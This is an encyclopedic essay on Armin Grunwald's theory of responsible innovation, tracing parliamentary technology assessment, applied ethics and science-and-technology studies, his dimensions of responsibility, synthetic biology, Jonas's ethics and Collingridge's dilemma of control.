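# Responsible innovation: Armin Grunwald's framework of technology assessment, applied ethics and science-and-technology studies, and its use on AI

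## The three fields and how responsible innovation grew out of them

Responsible innovation means bringing foresight, ethical reflection and the views of those affected into research and innovation while the work is under way. European science policy calls it responsible research and innovation (RRI). Its supporters want to influence a technology while engineers and funders can still change it easily. But nobody knows at that stage what harm the technology will do, as David Collingridge pointed out in what he called the dilemma of control.

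Armin Grunwald, a German physicist and philosopher, set out a theoretical basis for responsible innovation in *Responsible Innovation* (Grunwald, 2011), where he presented it as bringing together three older fields. Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of a technology, meant to inform decisions about it. Applied ethics is the use of moral argument on practical questions, here whether and how people should develop or use a technology. Science-and-technology studies (STS) is social and historical research on how people make science and technology, and on how these and society shape each other.

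In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (Grunwald and Frigo 2026), an interview between two colleagues in Karlsruhe, Grunwald describes his career. After a doctorate in theoretical physics, he needed a salary and went into the software industry, where his work included luggage-handling software for a new airport. The change came as something of a shock, and he began to study philosophy as a counterweight. He first came across the term "technology assessment" in 1990, aged 30, when his local newspaper covered the founding of an assessment office at the German parliament, the Bundestag. His first job in the field was at the German Aerospace Center. Since 1999 he has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest German institute of its kind, and since 2002 he has also headed the parliamentary office he had read about, known by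 its German initials as TAB. He therefore writes about technology assessment as the head of two of its institutions, and he jokes about his "TA-bias" when he compares it with neighbouring fields.

### An office for Congress

Technology assessment began in the US Congress, where the term arose in the mid-1960s. In 1972 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the first institution to practise it. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, gives two reasons why Congress did this. Environmental damage and conflicts over modern technology had shaken the post-war faith in progress, so legislators wanted to know about side effects in advance. They also felt they were losing ground to the president and the federal departments, which had far more money, staff and access to scientists.

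The second complaint appears earlier in the congressional record than the first. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who objected in 1963 that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher called Congress "outmanned and outgunned" by the expertise of the executive agencies.

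Under the 1972 act, the office's basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. Committee chairs or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Staff hired outside contractors, often universities, to gather information and make a first analysis, then combined the results for Congress. They set out policy options and left the choice to the legislators. Over roughly two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

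Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment called its reports slow and costly, found bias in some of them, and argued that other agencies already did the same work. They also complained that the office gave the public too few ways to contribute and was inconsistent in identifying the ethical and social implications of new science, two criticisms that bear more closely on what came later. After the Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, Congress stopped funding the office. It closed on September 29, 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, but since 2002 it has had its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, build up an assessment staff instead.

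### The move to European parliaments

European legislators had watched the American experiment closely. The Bundestag debated a German version as early as 1973, without result. France came first. Its parliament had concluded that it could not judge the government's big decisions on science and technology, and it voted unanimously in 1983 to create its own assessment office, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), a network of such offices. Delvenne, in a briefing note for the European Parliament, dates the Danish office to 1986. The Bundestag followed in 1990, after two commissions, although many experts expected its office to fail soon. EPTA was formed the same year. It now has 23 members, and its newest projects include a German study of the potential and risks of AI agents.

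The German office, TAB, shows how a parliament can keep such advice both useful and independent. The Bundestag contracts a research institution to run TAB for five years at a time, and ITAS has held the contract since 1990. According to Grunwald, committees and parliamentary groups submit 40 to 50 requests roughly every 18 months, of which TAB can handle about 12. The research committee chooses them by consensus, so the governing majority cannot block a question the opposition wants answered. Politicians take no part in the work after that. TAB's staff commission expert reports, weigh them, and present alternative courses of action with the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. Grunwald compares them to mapmakers, who show where the roads lead but do not choose the route.

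### From early warning to shaping

According to Grunwald, people working in technology assessment in the 1970s thought that technology followed its own course, a view called technological determinism. If nobody can alter that course, assessors can only anticipate harm and warn politicians, who may then prevent some of it or compensate for it.

During the 1980s, sociologists and historians of technology undermined that view. They studied how particular technologies had come about and emphasised how social needs and values shape them. If choices produced a technology, different choices could have produced a different one, so assessors have a reason to start work while people are still making those choices.

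The break was probably less clean than this account implies. The duties Congress gave its office in 1972 already included identifying alternative technological methods for carrying out a programme, which would make no sense if technology's course were fixed. In *Technology assessment*, Grunwald describes the 1960s and 1970s as a time of "control optimism", when many people expected the state, with enough social science, to steer technology in whatever direction society wanted. That hope failed as well. Sociologists such as Niklas Luhmann objected that business, science, law and politics each follow their own rules, and that no central authority has a view of the whole. The idea of steering technology was therefore older than the 1980s, and what was newer was doing some of this steering during design, with the people who build and use the technology.

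Constructive technology assessment turned this idea into a method in which assessors feed social research and the views of affected groups into the design of a technology. It developed particularly in the Netherlands and Denmark. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe it as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening the processes of design, development and implementation, mainly through dialogue and early contact with new participants. It aims to prevent failures like the Dutch rollout of smart electricity meters, which the Netherlands had to abandon because people recognised the privacy problem too late, as Stilgoe and Guston recall in *Responsible research and innovation*. Parliament might have learned of the problem from an early-warning study, but in a constructive assessment the meter's designers would have heard the objection and could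 have changed what the device recorded.

### Three settings for assessment

The early-warning office continued alongside the newer approaches, and technology assessment now covers several different kinds of work. Grunwald sorts them by who needs the advice. In 2011 he counted four branches, including one on innovation processes and the gap between inventions and what society demands. His later work has three, which he calls the "trinity" of technology assessment.

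The first is policy advice, in which assessors deal with the conditions under which a technology develops, such as safety standards, civil rights or priorities for research funding, and leave the technology itself to others. In 2003, for example, a TAB study of nanotechnology prompted the Bundestag to call on the federal government to promote research on the possible health risks of very small engineered particles (nanotoxicology). Grunwald himself estimates that most TAB studies work less directly, by helping parties form a position on something new to them.

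The second setting is public dialogue, and a well-known Danish form of it is the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, which the government set up in the 1980s, chose lay citizens by lot to deliberate for a few days with help from experts. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, more than 20 such conferences took place between 1987 and 2011. At one held in Copenhagen over four days in September 1995, the lay panel considered gene therapy, including whether Denmark should allow it at all. The panel wrote the final document, which the Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* reproduces alongside the experts' papers. The case for public dialogue rests partly on knowledge, since those affected may notice things that experts miss, and partly on legitimacy, since the judgement involves values on which experts have no special authority.

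In the third setting, engineering, assessors work with the people who design the product. In 1991, the Association of German Engineers approved a guideline on technology assessment that asked its members to consider values such as environmental compatibility and the common good, as well as technical and economic performance. Grunwald suspects that this may be the largest of the three settings, if it includes every engineer who calculates a product's environmental burden over its whole life. But in the interview with Frigo, he finds "relicts of determinism" in the hope that building good values into a design will prevent bad consequences. People use things in ways their designers never imagined, so someone has to keep watching a technology after its release, however careful the design.

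The settings overlap in practice. Citizens' panels have advised parliaments, and engineers now involve users in parts of the design process. Grunwald offers the scheme to help practitioners compare experience and does not claim that it divides the field exactly.

### What ethicists and STS scholars do

Applied ethics distinguishes morals, the rules people live by, from ethics, which examines whether those rules can be justified, including to people who live by different ones. In Grunwald's view, ethicists are needed only where moral rules conflict or offer no guidance. If everyone involved in a project agrees that costs and benefits should decide it, economists can handle it. Disputes over nuclear risk, data protection or human cloning require ethics because the parties disagree about what kind of society they want as well as about the technical means.

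Philosophers took up technology rather late. Grunwald credits Hans Jonas's 1979 book on the principle of responsibility with starting a broad discussion, and conferences, institutes and ethics commissions multiplied from about 1980. Most of this work took place in universities, while the assessment offices worked close to parliaments, and the two groups paid each other little attention. TAB itself complained in a 1996 report that assessments of medical technology neglected ethical concerns. Grunwald remarks that the assessors seemed unaware of the extensive international literature on medical ethics that existed at the time.

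In a 1999 article, which he revisits with Frigo, Grunwald argued that ethics of technology had an "operational deficit" because its practitioners knew too little about how technologies develop or how politicians decide to give the concrete advice that policy requires. Technology assessment had a "normative deficit" because assessors, who knew a great deal about technology, tended to present their work as neutral and so never justified the values in it. TAB's rule against recommendations does not remove this problem, since the choice of words already carries a judgement. An assessor who writes of a nuclear plant's "residual risk", a phrase from the German debate, suggests that engineers have dealt with the rest.

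STS grew up in universities from the 1970s, mostly among sociologists, with some historians and philosophers. One example of its work is its criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where molecular biologists drew up rules for their own research on genetic modification. Many scientists still hold up the meeting as a model of self-regulation. According to the STS account that Stilgoe and Guston report, the participants treated genetic modification as a matter of health and safety and left out the economic and political questions, which is one reason neither scientists nor policymakers were ready for the later controversies over industrial biotechnology.

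Research of this kind can show who defined a problem and whose concerns dropped out, but not what the biologists ought to have done. Grunwald sees STS as a field of observers who explain events and avoid intervening in them, whereas technology assessment aims to influence decisions. Stilgoe and Guston, who both work in STS, would dispute his description of their field. They write that STS scholars often want to improve matters as well as analyse them, and they count constructive technology assessment among the field's own contributions. Grunwald grants that the old separation has partly gone. But a scholar who moves from observing to helping with a design has to decide on what grounds one design is better than another. Ethicists argue that a survey of what people accept will not settle this, and the dispute over where such values should come from has never fully ended.

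### The 2011 paper

Responsible innovation took shape in the 2000s, when scholars from all these fields were working on nanotechnology. In 2001 the US government made "responsible development" one of the four goals of its National Nanotechnology Initiative. A year later David Guston proposed that universities set up centres for responsible innovation to counterbalance commercial pressure. European policymakers wanted to avoid a repeat of the public's rejection of genetically modified crops, which had surprised them and cost a good deal. Research funders in the Netherlands, Norway and Britain then wrote the idea into their programmes, though they defined it differently.

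Accounts of the origins of responsible innovation differ somewhat. Stilgoe and Guston place technology assessment, together with risk management, in the conventional approach to governing technology, and quote a colleague's description of current assessment practice as "almost entirely reactive, ponderous and bureaucratic". Grunwald sees responsible innovation as growing out of technology assessment, and calls it "a daughter of constructive TA plus explicit ethical reflection". Both accounts count constructive technology assessment, which both fields claim, among its sources.

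In his 2011 paper, Grunwald argued that any judgement about responsibility in innovation draws on moral rules, on the quality of the available knowledge about consequences, and on how power and duties are divided among those involved. No single discipline can examine all of these, so ethicists, social scientists and people experienced in technology assessment have to work together within the innovation process. He thought technology assessment had already achieved part of this cooperation. The new and harder part was to join ethics to the social sciences, and he warned that "mutual antipathy" between the two might be a major obstacle. By 2026 he described their relations as "peaceful cooperation", with questions still open about who can legitimately set the criteria when a conflict persists.

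## What it means to call an innovation responsible

Grunwald's argument for bringing the fields together starts from the word "responsible". He thinks people who apply it to science and technology are misled by the impression that such an everyday word needs no explanation. In his account, responsibility is something people attribute to themselves or to others, following certain rules, rather than a property that a person or a product simply has. For example, a court attributes responsibility for a car crash under the law of negligence, and a laboratory manager takes on responsibility for a freezer of dangerous samples by signing for it.

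In the word's standard legal sense, a person who is responsible has caused harm and must compensate for it or accept punishment, according to *Responsibility*, an essay on the ethics of innovation from about 2014. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls this backward-looking kind *ex post* responsibility. He distinguishes it from *ex ante* responsibility, which people bear for a state of affairs that their future actions will bring about. People who call for responsible nanotechnology mean the *ex ante* kind, since they want to prevent harm and not only collect damages afterwards. This kind is harder to attribute because the harm has not happened yet and the parties may not agree on what would count as harm.

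### Four places and three dimensions

Grunwald takes from the German philosopher Hans Lenk the idea that "responsible" leaves blanks in a sentence, which a speaker must fill in before the claim means anything definite. For science and technology he uses four:

- someone, such as a scientist or an engineer, is responsible
- for something, such as the results of a decision or the avoidance of a safety problem,
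- relative to a body of rules, which may include laws, principles, values and customs,
- and relative to the quality of the available knowledge about the consequences.

The knowledge in the fourth place can be deterministic (people know what will happen), probabilistic (they know how likely an outcome is) or possibilistic (they know only that it could happen).

Suppose a microbiologist plans to release an engineered soil bacterium in a field trial. She is responsible for keeping it within the plot, relative to the national rules on such releases and to what biologists know about its survival in open ground. If greenhouse tests have shown that one cell in a million survives the winter, her critics can argue about whether that is low enough. If nobody has run such tests, they know only that the bacterium might spread, and they argue instead about whether anyone may release an organism in that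 state of ignorance. The judgement may well differ between the two cases, even though only the available knowledge has changed.

Grunwald calls the first two places "more or less trivial", because the word "responsibility" makes no sense without them. The body of rules gives responsibility its moral dimension, and the quality of the knowledge gives it its epistemic dimension. He derives the governance dimension instead from his starting point that people attribute responsibility to one another. Whoever does so has to consider what the others can influence, and the attribution changes how people make decisions in that field afterwards.

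| Dimension | Questions it asks | Who investigates them |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Which criteria separate responsible from irresponsible decisions? Which ethical traditions should count, and what would follow from them? Do the people involved agree on the criteria? Can they justify this decision by them? | Applied ethics |
| Epistemic | What do people really know about the consequences? What could they learn from more research? How do the uncertainties compare? What is at stake if the worst case comes true? | Philosophy of science |
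| Governance | Who has the power to act and decide? Which groups does the matter affect, and should they help to distribute responsibility? Does it concern the whole political community, or can a smaller group settle it? What would a given distribution do to the field? | Social science, including STS |

The fields in the right-hand column differ slightly from those in the title of Grunwald's paper. The column adds philosophy of science and leaves out technology assessment, which he saw as already combining some of this work.

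The analysis gives good reason to think that a judgement about responsibility is incomplete if it leaves out one of the dimensions. An ethicist who condemns a technology for a consequence that nobody has reason to expect has neglected the epistemic questions, even if the moral reasoning is sound. Grunwald's further conclusion, that teams from several disciplines should do the work, does not follow from the grammar of the word "responsibility". A judge also has to consider rules, evidence and who had control over what, and does so without such a team. The case for teams depends on the practical claim that, with new technologies, each set of questions has become too difficult for people trained in another field.

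### Decisions that need no ethics

The great majority of decisions about technology do not call for this kind of inquiry. Grunwald describes them as "business as usual", meaning that people accept the existing rules and the assumptions about responsibility in them. He names five conditions for this. The 2011 paper does not define them, but their plain meaning is clear in an invented case, a company that designs a new gas boiler for homes.

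- Pragmatic completeness: the rules cover every question that the decision raises. For an ordinary boiler, the codes on gas safety, exhaust and guarantees would normally be enough. They would fall short if the boiler recorded when the residents were at home and no rule settled who could see the record.
- Local consistency: the rules that bear on this decision do not contradict one another, whatever conflicts exist elsewhere in law or morality. The condition would fail if the safety code required a new flue through an outside wall and a conservation order forbade any change to that wall.
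- Sufficient lack of ambiguity: the people involved read the rules in much the same way. A requirement for "adequate ventilation" causes no trouble until the designer counts an open window as ventilation and the inspector does not.
- Acceptance: the people concerned accept the rules as a basis for the decision. Neighbours who consider the exhaust limit far too lax will not be satisfied to hear that the boiler meets it.
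- Compliance: people follow the rules in practice. A rule that installers must test for leaks settles little if most of them skip the test.

If all five conditions hold, Grunwald sees no need for explicit ethical reflection. An engineer choosing a valve, for example, can consult the code. Grunwald first set out this test in an article against overestimating the role of ethics in technology, and by this test most engineering does not need ethicists.

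The test has a gap, however, because all five conditions concern the rules and the people who live by them, not the quality of the knowledge. In an older essay on sociology and ethics, Grunwald mentions chlorofluorocarbons, whose effect on the ozone layer was unknown to the people who caused it until the 1980s. A refrigerator manufacturer in 1960 could have used them and still met all five conditions. If "completeness" were read so broadly that every unknown side effect counted as an open question, no decision would pass. It seems better to accept that the test detects only moral problems that people have already noticed, and that somebody has to look for unnoticed harm separately.

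### Three responses to normative uncertainty

A new technology can break any of these conditions. In *Ethische Aspekte der Nanotechnologie. Eine Felderkundung*, a 2004 survey of the ethical aspects of nanotechnology, Grunwald writes that innovations "disturb" established customs when they raise new questions or cast doubt on attitudes people had taken for granted. The disturbance may come from the goals of the work. Hardly anyone objects to curing Alzheimer's disease, but a crewed mission to Mars is expensive and its benefit is hard to measure. It may also come from the means, such as experiments on animals or human embryos, or from unintended side effects.

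Grunwald calls the resulting situation normative uncertainty. Accepted moral rules conflict, are unclear, or do not cover the new case, so people can reasonably dispute what would be responsible. He sees three ways to respond.

A society can reject the innovation, give up its benefits and keep its rules as they are. Grunwald calls this the techno-sceptic approach and thinks societies usually take it only when there is a categorical argument against the technology, one that no benefit could outweigh. His example is reproductive cloning, which many countries prohibit. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas has also made a categorical argument against changing the human germ line, the genes people pass on to their children, but other philosophers dispute it, so it has not had the same effect.

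The constructive approach keeps the rules fixed and redesigns the innovation to remove the cause of the trouble. If a product's manufacture requires animal experiments, its makers may find a process that does not. If the planned site for nuclear waste lies in a region sacred to an indigenous people, the government can look for another site. Constructive technology assessment and value sensitive design both take this approach. In value sensitive design, engineers treat moral values as requirements for a product from the beginning.

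Under the third approach, which Grunwald calls techno-optimistic, people change the rules to make room for the technology. They may decide, for instance, to permit some embryo research that the rules had ruled out. Less dramatic changes are common, such as when a government tolerates a technology's risks for the sake of its benefits and requires precautions in return. Grunwald says the change must not conflict with "essential ethical principles", but he does not say which principles are essential, and the parties to such disputes tend to disagree about that.

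Real decisions often mix the three options, though he presents them as the only ones. For example, a government may use a moratorium, which is a temporary rejection, to find out whether redesign is possible. Redesign also works in fewer cases than its popularity among assessors suggests. It works when the problem comes from a feature engineers can remove and everyone agrees on the rules the new version must meet. If people object to a technology's purpose, as they do with reproductive cloning, redesign cannot resolve their objection.

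### Synthetic biology

Grunwald tried out his analysis on synthetic biology, in which researchers use engineering methods to alter living systems and hope one day to build organisms from scratch. He presented the paper as a keynote at a doctoral conference on technology assessment in Portugal in June 2011, according to his record in the university repository. At the time, most of the products promised from synthetic biology were still a long way off.

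Grunwald groups the moral questions about synthetic biology by the rules that the technology unsettles. The first group concerns biosafety, which is protection against accidents, and biosecurity, which is protection against deliberate misuse. It includes the questions of how safe is safe enough, and whether expected benefits may be weighed against these risks at all or "knock-out arguments" forbid the comparison. Ethicists knew such questions from other technologies but had to answer them again for synthetic biology. Another question is whether an artificial organism has a moral status like that of a natural one. Many ethical theories distinguish between living and non-living things, but it is unclear how they apply to a living thing that an engineer assembled. Finally, some people feared that synthetic biologists were "playing God" because they wanted to create new organisms, whereas genetic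 engineers had modified existing ones.

All of this assumes that we can say what people are responsible for. The Ilulissat Statement, from a scientific symposium in Greenland in June 2007, cast doubt on this. Its signatories expected synthetic biology to be as pervasive in fifty years as electronics had become. They called the field's applications and impacts "impossible to predict" at such an early stage, but said present decisions would have "enormous impact on the shape of this future".

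Grunwald takes these claims literally and shows that they undermine each other as a basis for responsibility. A person must be responsible for something, which is the second of his four places. If nobody has any idea what today's decisions will lead to, future impacts cannot fill that place, however large they turn out to be, and an ethics of responsibility would be obsolete. He therefore separates concerns by how far ahead they lie and examines what knowledge supports each. For synthetic biology in 2011, he concluded that this left mainly the research itself: how scientists conduct it, what the discipline as a whole is responsible for, and how far the state should supervise them.

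The argument is valid, but it depends on complete ignorance, which is rare. In 1993 the sociologist Gotthard Bechmann had argued that the ethics of technology was losing its subject matter because technology's consequences were unpredictable. Grunwald dismissed this in the older essay as a "sham argument". He replied that many aspects of a technology are foreseeable, above all the purposes for which people develop it. He added that when the consequences are uncertain, going ahead imposes a risk on others, which needs moral justification even more. He accepted Bechmann's argument only in the extreme case, where no approach to shaping technology would help.

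The two positions are compatible, and together they extend responsibility beyond the conduct of research. A biologist in 2011 could not say what an engineered microbe would do to the energy industry, but could say that the project's purpose was to make fuel, and others could ask whether this was a good use of public money. Grunwald allows for this question when he calls for democratic discussion of the research agenda. The case also shows that he was too quick to call the second place trivial, since identifying what someone is responsible for is the main difficulty with any technology at this stage.

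The answer also changes as the science advances. *Mismatched and misaligned*, Hey's analysis of interviews with 16 academic biotechnologists in the western United States, describes the creation of whole genomes and organisms from scratch as imminent or already possible. Concerns that were too speculative to assign to anyone in 2011 may now relate to something identifiable, so responsibilities assigned when a field begins need regular revision.

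#### The protest of 2006

Calling research responsible raises the question of who should answer for it. Synthetic biologists gave their own answer in 2006, when participants in the field's second conference approved a memorandum on their responsibility. In a joint letter, 35 non-governmental organisations protested, including Greenpeace, the Third World Network and the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies. According to Grunwald, they called self-regulation undemocratic because scientists should not decide such far-reaching questions about their own activities. They wanted a broad investigation of the social consequences, whereas the scientists had concentrated on misuse by terrorists and similar actors. They also demanded that social groups take part in discussions of the research agenda.

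The complaint resembles one that STS scholars had made about the Asilomar conference thirty years earlier. Grunwald reads it as a dispute about how responsibility is distributed, which makes the governance dimension useful here. Even if a set of laboratory rules were morally sound and based on the best available evidence, the organisations could still object that the wrong people had written it, so better toxicology or ethics would not have answered them.

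Grunwald largely accepts the demand for participation. Neither scientists nor philosophers can settle questions about the direction of research alone, and he wants a democratic discussion of them. But he does not release scientists from responsibility. They understand their own field and are the first to learn of new developments in it, so they have a particular duty to inform the public early and take part in the debates that follow.

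The organisations' demand for a study of social consequences is harder to reconcile with his position. If the long-term effects of synthetic biology were too uncertain for anyone to be responsible for them, a broad study of them would have had little to examine. Grunwald does not discuss this. He could reply that some consequences are more immediate, such as which companies will control the new techniques, and that assessors can at least examine the assumptions behind predictions about the rest.

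### Many contributors

When scientists, companies, governments and citizens all share responsibility, none of them may end up being held responsible. *Responsibility* uses the atomic bomb as an example. Physicists made the discoveries, other people developed the weapon, politicians and strategists chose to use it, and an airman released it. All of them contributed to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but hardly anyone would hold the founders of nuclear science responsible for all of it.

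Sociologists influenced by Niklas Luhmann drew the more radical conclusion that if no central authority steers technology, an ethicist who calls for responsibility is addressing nobody. Bechmann wrote that there is "not even an echo" when people call loudly for a new ethics.

Grunwald agrees that there is no such authority, but he asks why ethics should need one. In his view the objection relies on an old picture in which morality speaks to the whole of society from a single place. If decisions are scattered, ethical reflection can take place wherever people make them. The 2011 paper lists five such places:

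- Politicians prepare laws and programmes that bind everyone, including people who disagree on moral grounds.
- Company managers set the goals and specifications for products, and in doing so make assumptions about future customers.
- Engineers may come into conflict with their employers over safety or the environment.
- Consumers influence later products by what they buy and, less obviously, by what they tell market researchers.
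- Public debate changes what governments are willing to do, as it did before Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power.

The list also corrects a tendency in engineering ethics to expect too much of engineers. Grunwald points out that a product's commercial success, rather than its technical brilliance, usually decides the course of a technology, so managers are at least as responsible as engineers. He also rejects the excuse that an engineer is only a cog in the machine. Each person's share of the responsibility depends on the shares of the others.

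This answers the sociologists, since it shows that ethics has plenty of people to address. But all of them may still overlook a danger, even when each does what is customary. A company may rely on the regulator to catch dangerous products while the regulator relies on the company's tests, and the buyers trust both. Grunwald asks for the distribution of responsibility to be "as transparent as possible", which would at least make such a gap visible, but he offers no general rule for who has to fill it.

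According to *Responsibility*, Hans Jonas held that people are responsible to the degree that they know what is at stake and have the power to do something about it. Grunwald comes close to this when he gives scientists a special duty to inform because they know first, and when he asks how the capacity to act is distributed in a field. But the people who know about a danger are often not the ones with the power to act on it. A laboratory researcher may see a danger in a product but be unable to stop it, while a minister who could stop it has never heard of the danger. The duty to inform is therefore more important than it looks, because a researcher who fulfils it enables the minister to be responsible as well.

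### Jonas and the charge of emptiness

A person could fill in all four places and still not know whether an innovation is responsible. *Responsibility* makes this criticism of the definition given by René von Schomberg, an influential figure in the European Commission's work on the ethics of science. He defined responsible research and innovation as a process in which innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other" about whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. The essay objects that this definition makes responsibility only a tool for applying principles that come from elsewhere. Because responsibility then imposes no obligation of its own, the essay argues, it has been "demoralized" and can mean "everything and nothing".

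Grunwald's scheme is open to the same charge, since its third place accepts any body of rules. He admits in the 2011 paper that it is hard to say what distinguishes responsible from irresponsible innovation, and that the answer will vary with values, knowledge and context. There is a real risk that the word stays vague in practice. Hey notes that researchers and funders in synthetic biology use the term "responsibility" constantly, but that accounts of it have been neither developed in detail nor compared with ethical frameworks.

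Jonas's ethics, by contrast, has definite content. He thought that modern technology had given people unprecedented power over their environment, and that this required a new basic duty to act so that human life on earth can continue and to intervene when anything endangers it. The duty comes from the vulnerability of others, and his model for it is the newborn child. An adult who finds an abandoned baby has to help, whether or not anyone has assigned the task. This is his deepest difference from Grunwald, who thinks responsibility begins when somebody attributes it.

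Jonas also proposed the priority of the bad prognosis, a rule that in cases of doubt people should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of success. Grunwald considered how it would apply to engineered nanoparticles, which can enter the body through the lungs, the skin or the gut. In 2004, scientists knew very little about their long-term effects. He wrote that the rule would probably imply a moratorium on putting them on the market, which the ETC Group had already demanded in 2002. Supporters of a moratorium often pointed to asbestos, where ignorance of the long-term effects had ended in catastrophe.

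Grunwald took no position on the moratorium. He asked whether the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before they have proof of harm, applied to a case with so little evidence. He also asked how to weigh fairly concrete benefits against hypothetical risks, and whether experience with new chemicals and medicines could serve as a guide.

A follower of Jonas and a supporter of ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fill in three of the four places identically here, agreeing that manufacturers are responsible, that they are responsible for damage to health, and that the knowledge is poor. They differ over the rules, so one would halt sales and the other might allow them. The scheme cannot settle which of them is right, and to that extent the charge of emptiness is correct. But it does show that more agreement about the toxicology, as it stood in 2004, would not have ended their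 dispute, which is useful to know before commissioning another study.

In Grunwald's view, ethicists give only conditional advice: if you accept this principle, and the facts are as the toxicologists describe them, then this conclusion follows. He writes that ethics neither tells a divided society what to do nor decides what is permissible. Society as a whole makes the decision, through the institutions it has for the purpose. A society that wanted to follow Jonas could put his principle in the third place of the scheme and use the rest unchanged.

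The definite content of Jonas's account also creates problems. His duty of precaution requires knowledge of possible dangers, which is often missing when a technology is new. If an imagined disaster is enough to trigger the duty, it could stop almost any technology, including those that would prevent other disasters. *Responsibility* also reports the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's concern that an unlimited duty of care may make everyone responsible for everything. Since no one can live up to that, people may become fatalistic and answer only for their good intentions. The condition of knowledge and power limits the duty, but it also brings back the questions that Grunwald assigns to the epistemic and governance dimensions. Even *Responsibility*, which prefers Jonas to von Schomberg, ends by turning to Hegel's idea of an ethical life embodied in shared customs, laws and institutions, which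 is fairly close to Grunwald's body of rules.

Jonas has the stronger argument on one point, the obligation to people not yet born. Grunwald concedes that ethical limits to technology are possible only "if they are wanted". If the people who develop a technology refuse to reflect on it, no further argument can make them. This may be realistic for a dispute among adults who can all speak up. But a long-lived technology will also affect many people who are not yet born and cannot attribute responsibility to anyone. In Grunwald's scheme they count only if someone alive today writes them into the rules, whereas for Jonas the obligation to them already exists.

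## Collingridge's dilemma of control and his own answer to it

Jonas tied responsibility to knowledge and power. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that people rarely have both at once with a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know that it has, or will have, those effects, and they have to be able to change the technology. Early on they usually lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, change is difficult.

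Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how engineers designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later the effects were obvious and the car was very hard to change.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that Collingridge kept calling this a dilemma but never wrote it out as one. Croy supplies two formal versions. Put together with the two conditions, they come to roughly this:

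1. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology.
2. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so.
3. Once a technology is mature, people know its consequences, but changing it has become costly and slow.
4. Any attempt at control takes place either while the technology is young or once it is mature.
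5. Therefore, any attempt at control either lacks the necessary knowledge or is costly and slow.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 to 4, and premise 1 explains why it matters. The conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody can control technology, because people can still do things that are costly and slow. Collingridge wrote only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible".

### Time, knowledge and the power to act

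Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions behind the argument, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They think changes in the way scientists work have made all three doubtful.

The assumption about time is that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one. Liebert and Schmidt object that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also think he relies on a linear model of innovation, in which research leads to development and then to the market. The model leaves out feedback, such as user complaints that send engineers back to the laboratory.

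Croy has a similar doubt about the word "new". The car was new in 1908, but it is less clear that the electric car was new in 1990, when forecasters could say far more about its consequences, even if they could not predict everything. Croy concludes that many technologies, perhaps most, lie between the two stages, where people can make reliable predictions to some degree. If so, premise 4 is false as it stands. There is still a trade-off, since people in the middle period know more than they did at the start but can change less. Whether they get a good opportunity to act depends on whether their knowledge grows faster than the difficulty of making changes.

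Premise 2 contains the assumption about knowledge. Collingridge wrote that nobody can foresee a technology's future development "in any detail", and he concluded that early assessors have nothing to work with. According to Liebert and Schmidt, this reduces knowledge to predicted facts. They argue that much of today's basic research is "technoscience", which scientists pursue with practical uses in mind from the start, so assessors can examine its purposes while funders are still drawing up the programme. Grunwald made a similar point in his reply to Bechmann, arguing that purposes are foreseeable. The point is fair, but everyone in 1908 knew that cars were for transport and could not have predicted smog from that, so knowing a technology's purpose is not enough to foresee its side effects.

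Experience with regulation gives a stronger reason to doubt premise 2. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. An engine of a completely new design still burns fuel, and chemists know what combustion emits and what happens to those emissions in the air. The article attributes most of the major successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over some forty years to cases like this. It finds control harder when the harm arises through a newly identified mechanism or depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. Premise 2 is still largely true for these cases.

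The third assumption is about who has the power to act. Liebert and Schmidt compare Collingridge's controller to an engineer who observes and adjusts a machine tool from outside. In practice this controller is usually a government. But researchers, companies and other groups help develop a technology and can change its direction from within. This is also why Grunwald listed so many places where ethical reflection can happen.

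Even governments that act late have done better than premise 3 might suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the usual pattern, in which countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Those who wanted controls often lost at first, but did better as the harm grew and engineers showed that they could reduce it at moderate cost. The article counts this as success only if the delay does not lead to sudden environmental collapses or irreversible damage.

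Nuclear power is a more surprising example, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most clearly. The article reports that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused no projected deaths from radiation. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. Air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article credits nuclear power's good record to several layers of protection and to the small number of technically competent organisations that run the plants. These figures are strong evidence against the view that nobody could control the risk of accidents. But a good safety record does not answer Collingridge's main complaint, which was that a country that had chosen nuclear power could not easily reverse that choice.

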